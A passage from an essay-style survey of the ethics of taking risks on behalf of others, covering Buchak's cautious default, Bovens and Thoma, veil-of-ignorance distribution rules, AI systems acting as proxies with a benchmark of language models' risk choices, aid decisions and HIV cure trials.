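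It isn't obvious which account fits real people. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán imagine two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. On Buchak's account, they have the same ends but different strategies for reaching them. But Pat may mind the wait less because it makes her safe, in which case safety is one of the things she wants.

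Thoma mentions some evidence that people's attitudes contain both elements. A chooser might then have to defer to one and not the other, with no practical way to tell them apart. The son could ask his mother whether she would mind the gamble even if it paid off, but if she said yes, she might only mean that she would resent him for ignoring her.

Even if caution is only a means, a chooser might still be obliged to respect it, though some means clearly don't require respect. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the one on the left when two heads of lettuce look equally good. Someone shopping for him wouldn't wrong him by taking the one on the right. Makins similarly accepts that a doctor need not agonise over a decision just because the patient would have, or list pros and cons just because the patient likes lists.

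More depends on the mother's caution than on the lettuce habit, because her attitude settles whether she faces a 10% chance of losing 18 years, while the shopper gets the same salad either way. Her caution may also be part of her character and matter to her sense of who she is. Dylan Murray and Buchak have argued that an attitude to risk is more like a resolution, a decision about how to weigh the chances of better and worse outcomes. Thoma thinks such an attitude could be morally more significant than a habit, but she doubts that this is enough reason to defer to it. A resolution may put rational pressure on the person who made it. But if that pressure comes from her goal of governing herself, as in Michael Bratman's work, it doesn't obviously apply to somebody else who acts for her.

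These doubts matter less when the chooser has instructions. If the son agreed to act for his mother and she told him to take no chances, he is obliged to do as she said, whatever kind of attitude her caution is. A health ministry has made no such agreement with its patients. It might still defer to their attitudes to risk because the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life, but neutrality may not require this, since caution may be a way of pursuing a good life rather than a conception of one.

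### A chooser who is more cautious than the person herself

Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to a person's attitude to risk when we know it. Bovens has the opposite intuition, and would let the chooser be more cautious than the person would be, even when the person's own choices would be fully informed and ideally rational. Thoma takes Bovens's point to be that the chooser's feeling of responsibility is a sign that whoever has to make the choice has a right to decide which attitude to apply.

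Doctors seem to share some of Bovens's caution. In *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018) report telephone interviews with a representative sample of 1,568 French general practitioners. The doctors rated on an 11-point scale how willing they were to take risks in daily life, with money, with their own health and with their patients' health. They were more willing to take risks with their own health than with their patients'. This fits Bovens's point about responsibility, though fear of blame could again explain it.

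On Bovens's view, the person affected may lose a lot because the chooser is cautious. Suppose the mother is bold, with r(p) = √p, and would give up at most 0.92 years to avoid the risk in Treatment 2. If her son is cautious, with r(p) = p², and may apply his own attitude, he can make her give up as many as 3.42 years, which is 2.5 more than she would accept.

Thoma also asks why the chooser's right should extend only to caution. If she may choose the attitude, a bold chooser should be equally free to gamble for a cautious person. Bovens could reply that people feel worse about causing a loss than about missing a gain. That is probably true of most people, but it is hard to see why the mother should give up years of her life because of it.

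### AI systems that act for their users

Some computer programs now make risky decisions for people, and it isn't always clear whom they stand in for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A self-driving car might stand in for its owner, who would otherwise make each decision at the wheel. It might instead stand in for its designer or a regulator, who decides how thousands of cars will behave.

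Designers usually build a system to achieve as much of a specified goal as possible on average, which makes the system risk-neutral. In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in this. However, if a designer must settle a hundred independent cases like this at once, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, compared with a certain 100. The chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so caution seems unreasonable from the designer's position.

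This argument is stronger when the advantage is larger and the choice comes up more often. Thoma also mentions a version in which the gamble has only a 34% chance of saving three people. A risk-neutral system must still take it, because it saves 1.02 people on average. But over a hundred cases, the gamble would save fewer than 100 people nearly half the time, and it would take about 27,000 cases to reduce that probability to 1%. A designer who expects only a few hundred cases can't justify risk neutrality in this version by saying that it will almost certainly save more people.

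In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes results in fewer expected deaths, but many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people.

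Some writers argue that owners should be able to adjust a self-driving car's ethical settings, and that fixed settings would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that overriding someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. In her example, the car's passenger is safe whatever happens, so a car that follows its owner's attitude to risk isn't deferring to anyone whose life is at stake.

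Deferring to the user's attitude to risk makes more sense when she bears the risk, as with her own savings. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck and her co-authors distinguish two ways to think of an AI system that acts for a user. A *proxy agent* represents her, for instance by sending emails and arranging meetings in her name, and should copy her attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to good results, and its developers set its attitude to risk or limit the range of attitudes she can choose from.

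They compare such tools with the menu of portfolios an investment firm offers. In an illustration from Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. Customers choose how much risk to take, but the menu has no all-stock or all-bond portfolio.

Developers can also compromise by copying the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, starting with a default that adjusts partway towards hers, or using attitudes common among people like her. Even if they defer to her fully, they have to decide what to copy, because a saver may be cautious both about each investment and about how much she will have when she retires. A program that keeps all her money in safe deposits follows her caution about each investment, but it will very probably leave her with less to retire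 on.

Luhan Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested whether language models choose differently for different beneficiaries. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a preprint dated November 2026, they offered nine models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens, an invented currency, and a 50-50 gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Each model chose for itself, for a human user and for another AI. When choosing for someone else, it had to estimate what the user or AI would prefer.

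The researchers varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure thing. A lower switching point means more caution. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5, presumably because it prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but not to a sure 10.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
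| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models in the table were reliably more cautious for a person than for themselves. In the direct comparisons, the shift ranged from 0.39 tokens for Gemini to 1.82 for Kimi. The other four models showed no meaningful differences between beneficiaries. When told that each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini became more cautious by another 0.67 tokens and Sonnet by 0.25, while GPT-5.6 did not change.

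The result for Opus is less reliable than it looks. Its switching point was 1.10 tokens lower when choosing for a person than for itself, but in a separate test it shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the sure amounts together or one at a time. Gemini's switching point differed less between choosing for a person and for itself, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers varied the presentation and wording.

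The models also had no information about the person they were choosing for, so the experiment cannot show whether they would defer to that person's attitude to risk if it were known. They had to guess or use a default. It is reasonable to guess that a stranger is cautious, because in the experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and only 6–15% were risk-seeking.

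But a model may be cautious for reasons unrelated to what the person would prefer. In another test, the researchers asked models to manage a pension fund for teachers and choose between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. In one reply, Opus rejected the gamble partly because the teachers "did not consent to it". That reason is closer to Bovens's concern about responsibility than to an estimate of the teachers' attitudes to risk, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

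### Where deference gives out

To defer to someone's attitude to risk, a chooser has to know what it is, and sometimes she can find out by asking. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings*, a questionnaire study, found that patients, carers and hospital staff could all discuss risk in a structured way and use the information to make decisions. They generally tolerated less risk with health than with money, so a daughter who knows only how her father invests may overestimate the risk he would accept in surgery. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger has no evidence of the patient's attitude to risk, and Buchak would have her use the most cautious reasonable one.

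Some attitudes are too extreme to follow. Suppose a patient would accept the certain loss of 15 years to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18, which means she gives that 10% chance a weight of more than 80%. Makins's refinement doesn't rule out following her attitude if she has thought about her caution and approves of it. He leaves open whether doctors should defer to irrational preferences, because the right to make unwise choices for oneself may not include a right to have someone else make them. Respect for her might still be a reason to do what she wants, but it is hard to believe that giving up 15 years would be good for her.

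Clatterbuck and her co-authors similarly argue that nobody should build a self-driving car that copies a reckless owner's habit of going 30 miles an hour over the limit. But a reckless driver also endangers other people, who have their own attitudes to risk.

Those attitudes may conflict even when all of them are reasonable. Suppose a hospital can offer only one of Thoma's two treatments, and a patient who takes Treatment 1 loses 2 years. A patient with r(p) = p² wants Treatment 1 and a risk-neutral patient wants Treatment 2, so the hospital cannot defer to one of them without overriding the other.

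## Being as cautious as reason allows

People often have to choose for someone else before they can learn anything about that person's attitude to risk. Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is in moderate pain. He has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and the two are equally likely. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks that anyone who doesn't know his preferences should give him ice. They would be open to criticism for applying heat even if he turned out to have a spasm and would have chosen heat himself.

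She bases her risk principle on cases like this. Under the principle, the chooser should follow the person's own attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise choose as if he had "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Because of the limit "within reason", she should apply heat if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely. Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the least bad worst outcome, would forbid heat however small the chance of a pulled muscle.

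If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, a doctor choosing between Thoma's two treatments for an unconscious stranger should give up as many as 3.42 years of the stranger's life to avoid the gamble. If she learns that he is risk-neutral, she should give up at most 1.8.

Buchak doesn't say whether the chooser must know the person's attitude to risk in general or only his attitude to the choice at hand, or whether the chooser should follow a known attitude that is unreasonable. She also leaves open whether a chooser's permission to gamble for someone comes from knowing his preferences or from his consent.

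### Reasonable and merely rational attitudes

Decision theory places few constraints on rational attitudes to risk. The risk function must give no weight to an impossible benefit and full weight to a certain one, and it must never give a higher probability less weight than a lower one. The function r(p) = p¹⁰⁰ meets these conditions, although it gives a 99% chance of a benefit a weight of only 0.37. If the risk principle used the most cautious rational attitude, choosers could hardly ever take a risk on behalf of a stranger.

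Buchak explains the narrower idea of reasonableness by comparing attitudes to risk with values and beliefs. One person may consistently prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and another may consistently believe that a mad scientist is controlling his finger. Neither contradicts himself, but the first has failed to respond to what is valuable and the second has failed to respond to the evidence. The person who never drives makes a similar mistake about risk.

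The comparison is less helpful than it looks. We can criticise the belief about the mad scientist because there is evidence against it. If there is also a fact about how much the worst case matters, and the person who never drives has got it wrong, we might expect one attitude to match that fact best. Buchak needs a standard that rules out extreme caution without singling out one attitude. This is possible, since a vague standard can exclude clear cases without ranking the rest, but she doesn't explain what the standard is.

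Buchak's definition of the default attitude also has a technical difficulty. The default gives each probability the lowest weight that any reasonable attitude gives it, so it may be more cautious than every reasonable attitude. Suppose Ann and Ben have the two most cautious reasonable attitudes. Ann gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.81 and a 50% chance a weight of 0.25, while Ben gives them 0.63 and 0.35. A gamble offers a 90% chance of at least one unit of wellbeing and a 50% chance of two. It is worth 1.06 to Ann and 0.98 to Ben, but only 0.88 by the default, which combines Ben's weight for the first unit with Ann's for the second. A chooser who follows the default would take a certain 0.95 units instead, though both Ann and Ben would prefer the gamble. Buchak could avoid this by using one person's attitude as the default, but then she would need a reason to choose Ann's over Ben's.

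### Complaints about risk and complaints about caution

Buchak bases the argument for the cautious default on what a chooser could say to the person affected. If no reasonable person would reject an option as too risky, nobody can fault the chooser for taking too much risk. Otherwise, she may be exposing the person affected to a risk he would have refused.

She doesn't think we owe people the same care about their tastes. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance may choose between vanilla and chocolate arbitrarily, and may reasonably pick chocolate after learning that most people like it. In the shoulder case, learning that most people would risk the heat should not sway the person choosing if a sizeable minority would refuse.

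But people can also complain about caution. Suppose doctors give Treatment 1 to 10,000 unconscious strangers, and each loses 3 years as a result. Roughly 9,000 of them would have lost nothing under Treatment 2, so they each lost 3 years to avoid a harm that would never have happened. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma asks why Bovens's chooser should have discretion only to be more cautious, and the same question applies here.

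Buchak accepts that a missed benefit needs justification. If the acquaintance has a spasm and gets ice, he can ask why he wasn't given heat, and we can answer that heat might have caused him intense pain. But if he has a pulled muscle and gets heat, it sounds irresponsible to tell him that heat might have brought relief. She concludes that a choice needs a stronger justification to someone who ends up in a worse state. With r(p) = p², each year the unlucky patient loses under Treatment 2 counts about 2.1 times as much, relative to its probability, as each year a luckier patient gives up under Treatment 1.

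Buchak's reasoning supports some caution, but not obviously as much as reason allows. She says that when things go badly, some people may need less justification than the most cautious reasonable default provides, but nobody could reasonably need more. A parallel argument could support the boldest reasonable default, since nobody could reasonably need more justification for a missed chance than the boldest reasonable person does. We can prefer the cautious default only if we already think that complaints about harm take priority. Buchak can reply that most people do think so, as their reactions to the shoulder case suggest, and that her argument would still work with a less cautious default.

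The shoulder case is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't specify how bad each outcome is. If intense pain is much worse than moderate pain, ice may be better on average, and even a risk-neutral chooser would use it. In Thoma's case every year counts equally, so only caution about wellbeing itself could justify taking 3.4 years from a stranger to spare him an expected loss of 1.8. Many people who would readily choose the ice will hesitate to make that trade.

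### From one person's caution to a rule for society

Buchak also uses the risk principle to argue about how a society should distribute benefits and burdens. She borrows a thought experiment from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose between social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Each arrangement is then a gamble for the chooser, who may turn out to be anyone in it. The argument has five steps:

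1. The people behind the veil agree on how good each position would be for whoever occupies it.
2. Each of them assumes an equal chance of being anyone. If a fifth of the population is poor, each has a 20% chance of being poor.
3. They evaluate these gambles by risk-weighted expected utility.
4. We should give all of them the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, as we would when choosing for strangers. They therefore all rank the gambles in the same way.
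5. The arrangement they prefer is the one society ought to choose.

She takes the first two steps from Harsanyi without arguing for them. The resulting rule, rank-weighted utilitarianism, has the same form as her formula for individual gambles:

W = u₁ + I(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + I(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + I(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the wellbeing of the worst-off group, and P₂ is the share of people who are at least as well off as the second-worst-off group. Buchak's importance function, I, gives the weight of a benefit that reaches only that share of people, and it is identical to the default risk function.

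Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil would maximise expected utility, so he concluded that society should maximise average wellbeing. Rawls denied that they could assign any probabilities and thought they would use maximin, which considers only the worst-off position. Buchak's rule falls between the two. Suppose the default is r(p) = p² and a society can choose among three policies. The first two each divide it into equal halves.

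| Policy | Average (Harsanyi) | Rank-weighted (Buchak) | Worst-off position (Rawls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half get 2 units, half get 10 | **6.00** | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| B: half get 4 units, half get 7 | 5.50 | **4.75** | 4.00 |
| C: everyone gets 4.5 units | 4.50 | 4.50 | **4.50** |

Each rule selects a different policy. On Buchak's rule, the worse-off half has three times the weight of the better-off half, so taking a unit from each person in the worse-off half is justified only if each person in the other half gains more than three. Harsanyi's rule would accept any gain above one unit, and Rawls's would accept none. (Rawls himself applied his rule to the distribution of goods such as income and opportunity, and only after securing everyone's basic liberties.)

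Buchak calls her view relative prioritarianism. She thinks people who are worse off than others have stronger claims because of their rank, rather than how badly off they are in absolute terms. Unlike many egalitarians, she doesn't hold that inequality is bad in itself.

Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one person, who can accept a loss at one time for a larger gain at another. Buchak's argument also moves from one person to many, but she thinks it still treats them as separate people. A person may take more risk with her own prospects than the default allows, because she will bear the loss herself, but nobody may make a similar trade between other people.

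If society must use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk and individuals may use any reasonable attitude, that would also explain why people tend to accept more risk for themselves than inequality between others. In a 1993 study by the health economist Erik Nord, participants gave the interests of the worst off about five times as much weight as those of the best off, but most were much less averse to risk in their own lives. However, any theory that requires more caution between people than within a life would predict the same difference. The rule also faces Jacob Nebel's objection about groups whose members share an attitude to risk.

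### Whether the chances are equal, or known

The second step requires more information than it appears to. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) argues that people behind the veil can use Buchak's rule only if they know how many people each principle of justice would put in each social class, because the sizes of the classes determine the probability of ending up in each one. Under Rawls's rule, they need to consider only the worst-off class.

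Weithman doubts that anyone could predict what a society would look like if it maximised average utility. One would have to know what wages would attract enough firefighters and doctors. That depends on how much each person values leisure and how satisfied each is with her own income once she sees what others earn.

Buchak anticipated part of this criticism in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). As Weithman reports, she asks us to suppose that, by a general law of human behaviour, a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two. People behind the veil could know this without becoming biased, since they still wouldn't know which class they would be in.

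Weithman replies that impartiality is not enough. Any such law would depend on a society's technology, culture and labour markets. Someone who relied on these facts to choose basic principles of justice would be treating the facts as fixed, and could not then use the principles to criticise them. He thinks fundamental principles should apply to people simply as free and equal persons, whatever society they belong to.

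It seems Buchak could answer that the class sizes affect which policy comes out best but not how much weight each rank receives. Whatever the sizes are, people with the default attitude will prefer the distribution with the highest rank-weighted total, so they can settle on that rule without facts about a particular society. Weithman could respond that they are choosing a public principle for people to live by, and can't foresee how it would work in practice without those facts.

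Even if Weithman is right, his objection is limited in scope. He grants that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to share scarce medical resources or the costs of climate policy. The risk principle also doesn't depend on the veil. A doctor who knows that a treatment has a 10% chance of shortening her patient's life by 18 years can apply the principle without imagining that she is someone else.

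Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, makes the intermediate assumption that people behind the veil have some idea of their chances but aren't sure of them. They therefore face ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. He asks us to compare a coin we know to be fair with one that has either two heads or two tails, though we have no idea which. We may think heads equally likely on either coin, but many people would pay more for a bet that pays $10 on heads if it uses the fair one.

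Stefánsson regards this aversion to ambiguity as a reasonable form of risk aversion. He argues that if we should attribute the most cautious reasonable attitude to people behind the veil, we should assume that they dislike ambiguity too. This favours equality, because not knowing their chances of being in each position makes no difference to people when everyone does equally well, and matters more the further apart the positions are.

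The rule he derives is a form of egalitarianism that differs in structure from the rules of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak. He notes that readers could take this as evidence that arguments from the veil are too sensitive to small changes in their assumptions to settle how society should distribute wellbeing. That conclusion seems right, because one thought experiment has produced four rules, which differ largely because the authors make different assumptions about what people behind the veil know and how cautious they are.

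In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak argues that principles that give special attention to the worst case are better based on caution about known risks than on aversion to ambiguity, because caution about known risks identifies the right ethical facts. This view has some appeal, since a person at the bottom of society seems to have a strong claim because she is badly off, and her claim would be no weaker if everyone had known the exact odds of ending up in her position.

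### Fairness among possible future selves

Buchak's argument from the veil moves from caution for one person to a rule for sharing among many. Her later argument moves in the other direction, by comparing a choice for one patient with a distribution among the patient's possible future selves. If we think it unfair for one person in ten to lose 18 years so that the other nine can avoid losing 2, we should be equally reluctant to treat one of a patient's future selves that way.

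Anyone who accepts both arguments needs independent support for at least one of them. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because caution for individuals justifies priority for the worse off, which justifies caution for individuals. Buchak allows in her 2017 article that the principles may support each other as parts of a coherent whole. That mutual support may satisfy people who already find both principles plausible, but it gives people who doubt both no reason to accept either.

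It also matters that only one of the patient's future selves will ever exist, whereas all ten people exist when nine benefit at the expense of a tenth. The tenth can see what the others received. If the patient is lucky, nobody has lost 18 years. In Buchak's defence, if the patient is unlucky, she will be just as real as the tenth person, and the thought that other versions of her might have done better won't comfort her much.

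If the comparison works, it seems to apply whether or not we know the patient's attitude to risk. The bold patient would rather take Treatment 2 than lose 1 year for certain, so according to the deferential part of the risk principle, the doctor should gamble for her. But her earlier boldness doesn't make the future self who loses 18 years any better off. If fairness to that future self required caution when the doctor knew nothing about the patient, we need to explain why it no longer does.

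Buchak (2017) suggests that the doctor could tell the unlucky patient that the risk had been worth it to her. Unlike the tenth person in a group, she is the same person who was willing to gamble. This is a good answer if she had agreed to let the doctor take risks for her, because she gave up her complaint in advance. It is less convincing if the doctor only inferred her boldness from her love of mountaineering. Buchak leaves open whether knowledge or consent permits a gamble, but the argument from future selves seems to favour consent.

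In the abstract of her July 2026 conference talk, Buchak (2026) applies her single schema for known and unknown attitudes to choices such as which charity to support or which policy to vote for. Since she connects all such choices with distribution, she apparently accepts that the comparison applies to known attitudes too. She mentions several ways of completing the schema, including one she prefers, but does not say which. It is therefore unclear whether she still holds the 2017 principle in its original form.

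### Caution toward vulnerable people

Sometimes people state their attitudes to risk, but the chooser has reason to doubt what they say. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, considers companies and aid agencies whose decisions expose poor people to danger. For example, a factory owner decides whether to build one emergency exit or two, and workers may die in a fire if he builds only one. The workers may understate how much they mind the danger because they are competing for jobs. A village that wants an agency to fund its project has a similar motive. Moving from a farm to a factory may also change a person's attitude to risk, and then it isn't clear whether the owner should follow the old attitude or the new one.

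Jonker prefers to let the people affected take part in the decision, where this is feasible and would make the decision respond to their attitudes. If they can't take part, or their answers would be unreliable, he proposes a "Vulnerability Veto". Under this rule, when two options have the same expected effect on wellbeing, the chooser must pick the one with the better worst outcome for vulnerable people. He reasons that a loss that others would recover from can push a poor person into lasting poverty and leave her with few worthwhile choices.

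This requirement is much weaker than Buchak's. If Thoma's patient were vulnerable, the veto would require Treatment 1 when it meant losing exactly 1.8 years, because the two treatments would then be equally good on average. If it meant losing 2 years, Jonker would let the doctor choose Treatment 2, which would have the better expected effect. Buchak's default would still require Treatment 1, and would do so for losses of up to 3.42 years. Jonker leaves open how much average benefit should outweigh a worse possible loss.

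Jonker's argument may also not be about attitudes to risk. If a bad harvest can trap a family in poverty for decades, a full account of the outcomes should include those decades, and a risk-neutral chooser who counted them would already be very careful. The veto would still matter when two options were equal after she had counted everything, but his evidence about lasting poverty does more to show how large the losses are than how cautious we should be about them.

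### Who decides what is reasonable

Buchak's default depends on where reasonable caution ends, and that is the vaguest part of her theory. If the most cautious reasonable attitude is r(p) = p¹·⁵, a doctor should give up as many as 2.6 of a stranger's years to avoid the risk in Treatment 2. The figure rises to 3.4 years with r(p) = p² and 4.9 with r(p) = p³. None of these attitudes is obviously absurd, and clear cases like the person who never drives don't help us choose between them.

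If each chooser may decide for herself how much caution is reasonable, a cautious doctor can treat her own attitude as the limit, which restores much of the discretion the principle was meant to remove. If we survey the public, somebody has to decide which of the most cautious answers to discard as unreasonable. Otherwise a few very anxious people would determine how doctors treat every unconscious stranger.

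Using the average attitude to risk would avoid giving the most cautious people so much influence. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* mentions a 2021 proposal by Scharding that public risks are justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept them. Buchak points out that people tend to give extra weight to very good outcomes as well as very bad ones, so a rule based on a typical or median attitude behind the veil would, oddly, favour the very best off along with the very worst off. That is a serious objection to using such an attitude to distribute wealth, but less clearly an objection to using it to choose a treatment for one patient.

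The kind of participation Jonker recommends could settle the question for a group that can meet and discuss it. Workers in a factory, for example, could agree on how much danger is too much, even if no philosopher could have told them in advance. Unconscious strangers and people who don't exist yet can't take part in such a discussion. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, denies that respect for future people's attitudes to risk requires us to be risk-averse on their behalf. This dispute affects how much we should do to prevent human extinction.

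## When it is reasonable to gamble for others

Buchak's cautious default is hardest to accept when the cautious option is very bad. For example, an aid worker might have to decide whether an orphaned girl should stay in a refugee camp or join a resettlement scheme. The girl is too young to have an attitude to risk that anyone could follow. If she stays, her wellbeing will be at level 4, on a scale where a minimally decent life needs 8. The scheme would give her a 30% chance of reaching level 10. If it fails, she will have lost her place in the camp and will be at level 2.

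The scheme's expected wellbeing is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so a risk-neutral aid worker would choose it. If the chance of success were only 20%, the expected wellbeing would fall to 3.6, and the aid worker would keep the girl in the camp.

| Attitude to risk | Value of the scheme at 30% | Value of the scheme at 20% | Chance of success at which it equals the camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | 2.72 | 2.32 | 50% |
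| Risk-neutral, r(p) = p | 4.40 | 3.60 | 25% |
| Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p | 6.38 | 5.58 | 6.25% |

If r(p) = p² is the most cautious reasonable attitude, Buchak's default forbids the scheme in both versions. Hecht (2020), in *Benevolent Risk-taking*, doubts that the risk principle holds in such cases. She finds its aim of improving the worst possible outcome hard to accept when a gamble is the only way out of destitution. She suggests that a chooser may adopt a risk-seeking attitude if the person they are choosing for is below some threshold and the gamble offers a chance of reaching it. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the threshold is the minimally decent life to which everyone is entitled, and Hecht intends the argument only for people whose attitude to risk is unknown.

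Thoma points out that this reverses Bovens's argument for caution, since a chooser could also feel responsible for depriving someone of her only chance of a decent life.

### Risks from vulnerability

Hecht builds on the philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm's 2006 work on why people take large risks with their own lives. Researchers had usually assumed that such people either accept the danger for what they may gain or misjudge how bad the result could be. Hayenhjelm argued that neither explanation fits people who gamble because they are badly off, have no reasonable alternative, and see some hope in the risky option. She added that people in this position are easily misinformed.

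This explains why desperate people gamble, but it doesn't show that they are right to, let alone that somebody else may gamble for them. Misinformation is a reason to hesitate. If the people offering a way out of destitution exaggerate the odds, an aid worker may choose a scheme believing it has a 30% chance of success when the real chance is 20%.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, therefore looks for a justification that the person affected could accept however the gamble turns out. She considers three and concludes that boldness is easier to justify when all the options are bad. In the orphan's case, if the scheme failed, the aid worker could tell her that she would not have had a decent life in the camp either, and that the scheme was her only chance of one.

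That counts for something, but the girl can reasonably reply that level 2 is much worse than level 4, because small differences matter a great deal to someone who has very little. She could also point out that with a 20% chance of success, four girls in five would have been better off staying in the camp.

### Boldness and a bad status quo

Many gambles that seem obviously right in desperate situations involve no risk-seeking. Suppose the scheme's chance of success is still 20%, but the camp is worse. If life there is at level 3, a risk-neutral chooser would take the scheme, since its expectation of 3.6 is higher. If life there is at level 1, even the most cautious chooser would take it, because the girl would be at level 2 even if the scheme failed. The aid worker has to be risk-seeking only if the camp is better than 3.6.

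The early years of the HIV epidemic were probably like the version with the terrible camp. According to *Ethics of HIV cure research*, a patient's best chance of survival then was often an unproven treatment that carried significant risk. A doctor did not need to be bold to recommend one, because the patient would probably die without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same kind of reasoning when he compares developing AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

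Measuring outcomes in money can be similarly misleading. A woman with $400 who needs $1,000 for an urgent operation might sensibly stake it all on a bet with a 30% chance of paying $1,000. She loses $100 on average, so she looks risk-seeking. But if $400 does almost nothing for her and $1,000 would save her life, the bet raises her expected wellbeing. The last $600 is worth far more to her than the first $400, which is the reverse of the diminishing returns that make people cautious about money.

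Neither explanation helps Hecht in the 20% version of the orphan's case, since the numbers already measure wellbeing. One could still say that reaching a decent life has moral value beyond the wellbeing it adds. If that extra value were at least 2 units, a neutral chooser would find the scheme at least as good as the camp, because a 20% chance of 2 units is worth 0.4. The chooser would then appear bold about wellbeing while being neutral about moral value. This may be the most plausible version of the view, but it depends entirely on how much extra value reaching a decent life has.

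### Volunteers in HIV cure trials

People sometimes take gambles with poor odds without being desperate. Most volunteers in today's HIV cure trials are otherwise healthy and on effective treatment, and many early studies offer them little or no direct benefit. Yet the systematic review *The Importance of Social Engagement in the Development of an HIV Cure* includes a survey from Thailand in which many people were willing to join trials that required them to stop treatment. 88% said they would join a trial that measured how soon the virus returned, and 68% said they would join one in which the virus stayed in the blood for longer.

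In *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, Buchak (2016) describes several possible motives for volunteering for a high-risk trial. A volunteer may want to help research, which even a failed trial does. He may badly want to stop taking pills every day. He may overestimate the chance of success, perhaps because researchers use the word "cure". Or he may understand the odds and be risk-seeking.

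To illustrate the last motive, Buchak describes someone who gives the best tenth of the possible outcomes a weight of 0.2. A trial that would leave nine in ten volunteers worse off by 1 unit and one in ten better off by 8 has an expected value of −0.1, but this person values it at −1 + 9 × 0.2 = 0.8, so he joins. Buchak thinks researchers should let him. If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, joining a trial isn't irrational just because its expected value is negative.

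Buchak thinks researchers should find out why each volunteer wants to join a trial, for instance by asking about a range of hypothetical gambles. These should involve health rather than money, and the volunteer's answers should not depend on whether researchers describe an outcome as a loss compared with life before HIV or as a gain over the volunteer's present condition. Ethics committees should ask whether some reasonable people would accept the trial's risks, and researchers should then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for it. She thinks current practice can keep bold people out of trials they have reason to join and admit cautious people to trials that are bad for them.

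A researcher might object that she is responsible for many volunteers. If 1,000 people join the trial in the example, about 100 gain 8 units and 900 lose 1, so the group loses about 100 units overall. Buchak replies that nobody experiences the group's average wellbeing. Each volunteer lives only his own life, and each thinks the gamble worthwhile.

It is hard to tell how many volunteers are really risk-seeking. *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'*, a qualitative study of HIV cure research in the United States, warns that people may accept more risk because they expect more benefit than an early trial can provide. *Perceptions of HIV cure research among people living with HIV in Australia* points to altruism as a key motive.

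*Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)* fits the second explanation. It asked people with and without HIV to imagine that they had less than six months to live. Of those with HIV, 71% would accept an experimental and probably high-risk intervention to help find a cure, compared with 41% of those without. Respondents with HIV were not more willing to join research in general (82% would if terminally ill, compared with 91% of the others), so they seem to have cared more about this particular cure. If so, many would accept the risk for the sake of other people, and their answers are weak evidence of how they weigh risks to themselves.

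### Choosing the gamble for someone who has not volunteered

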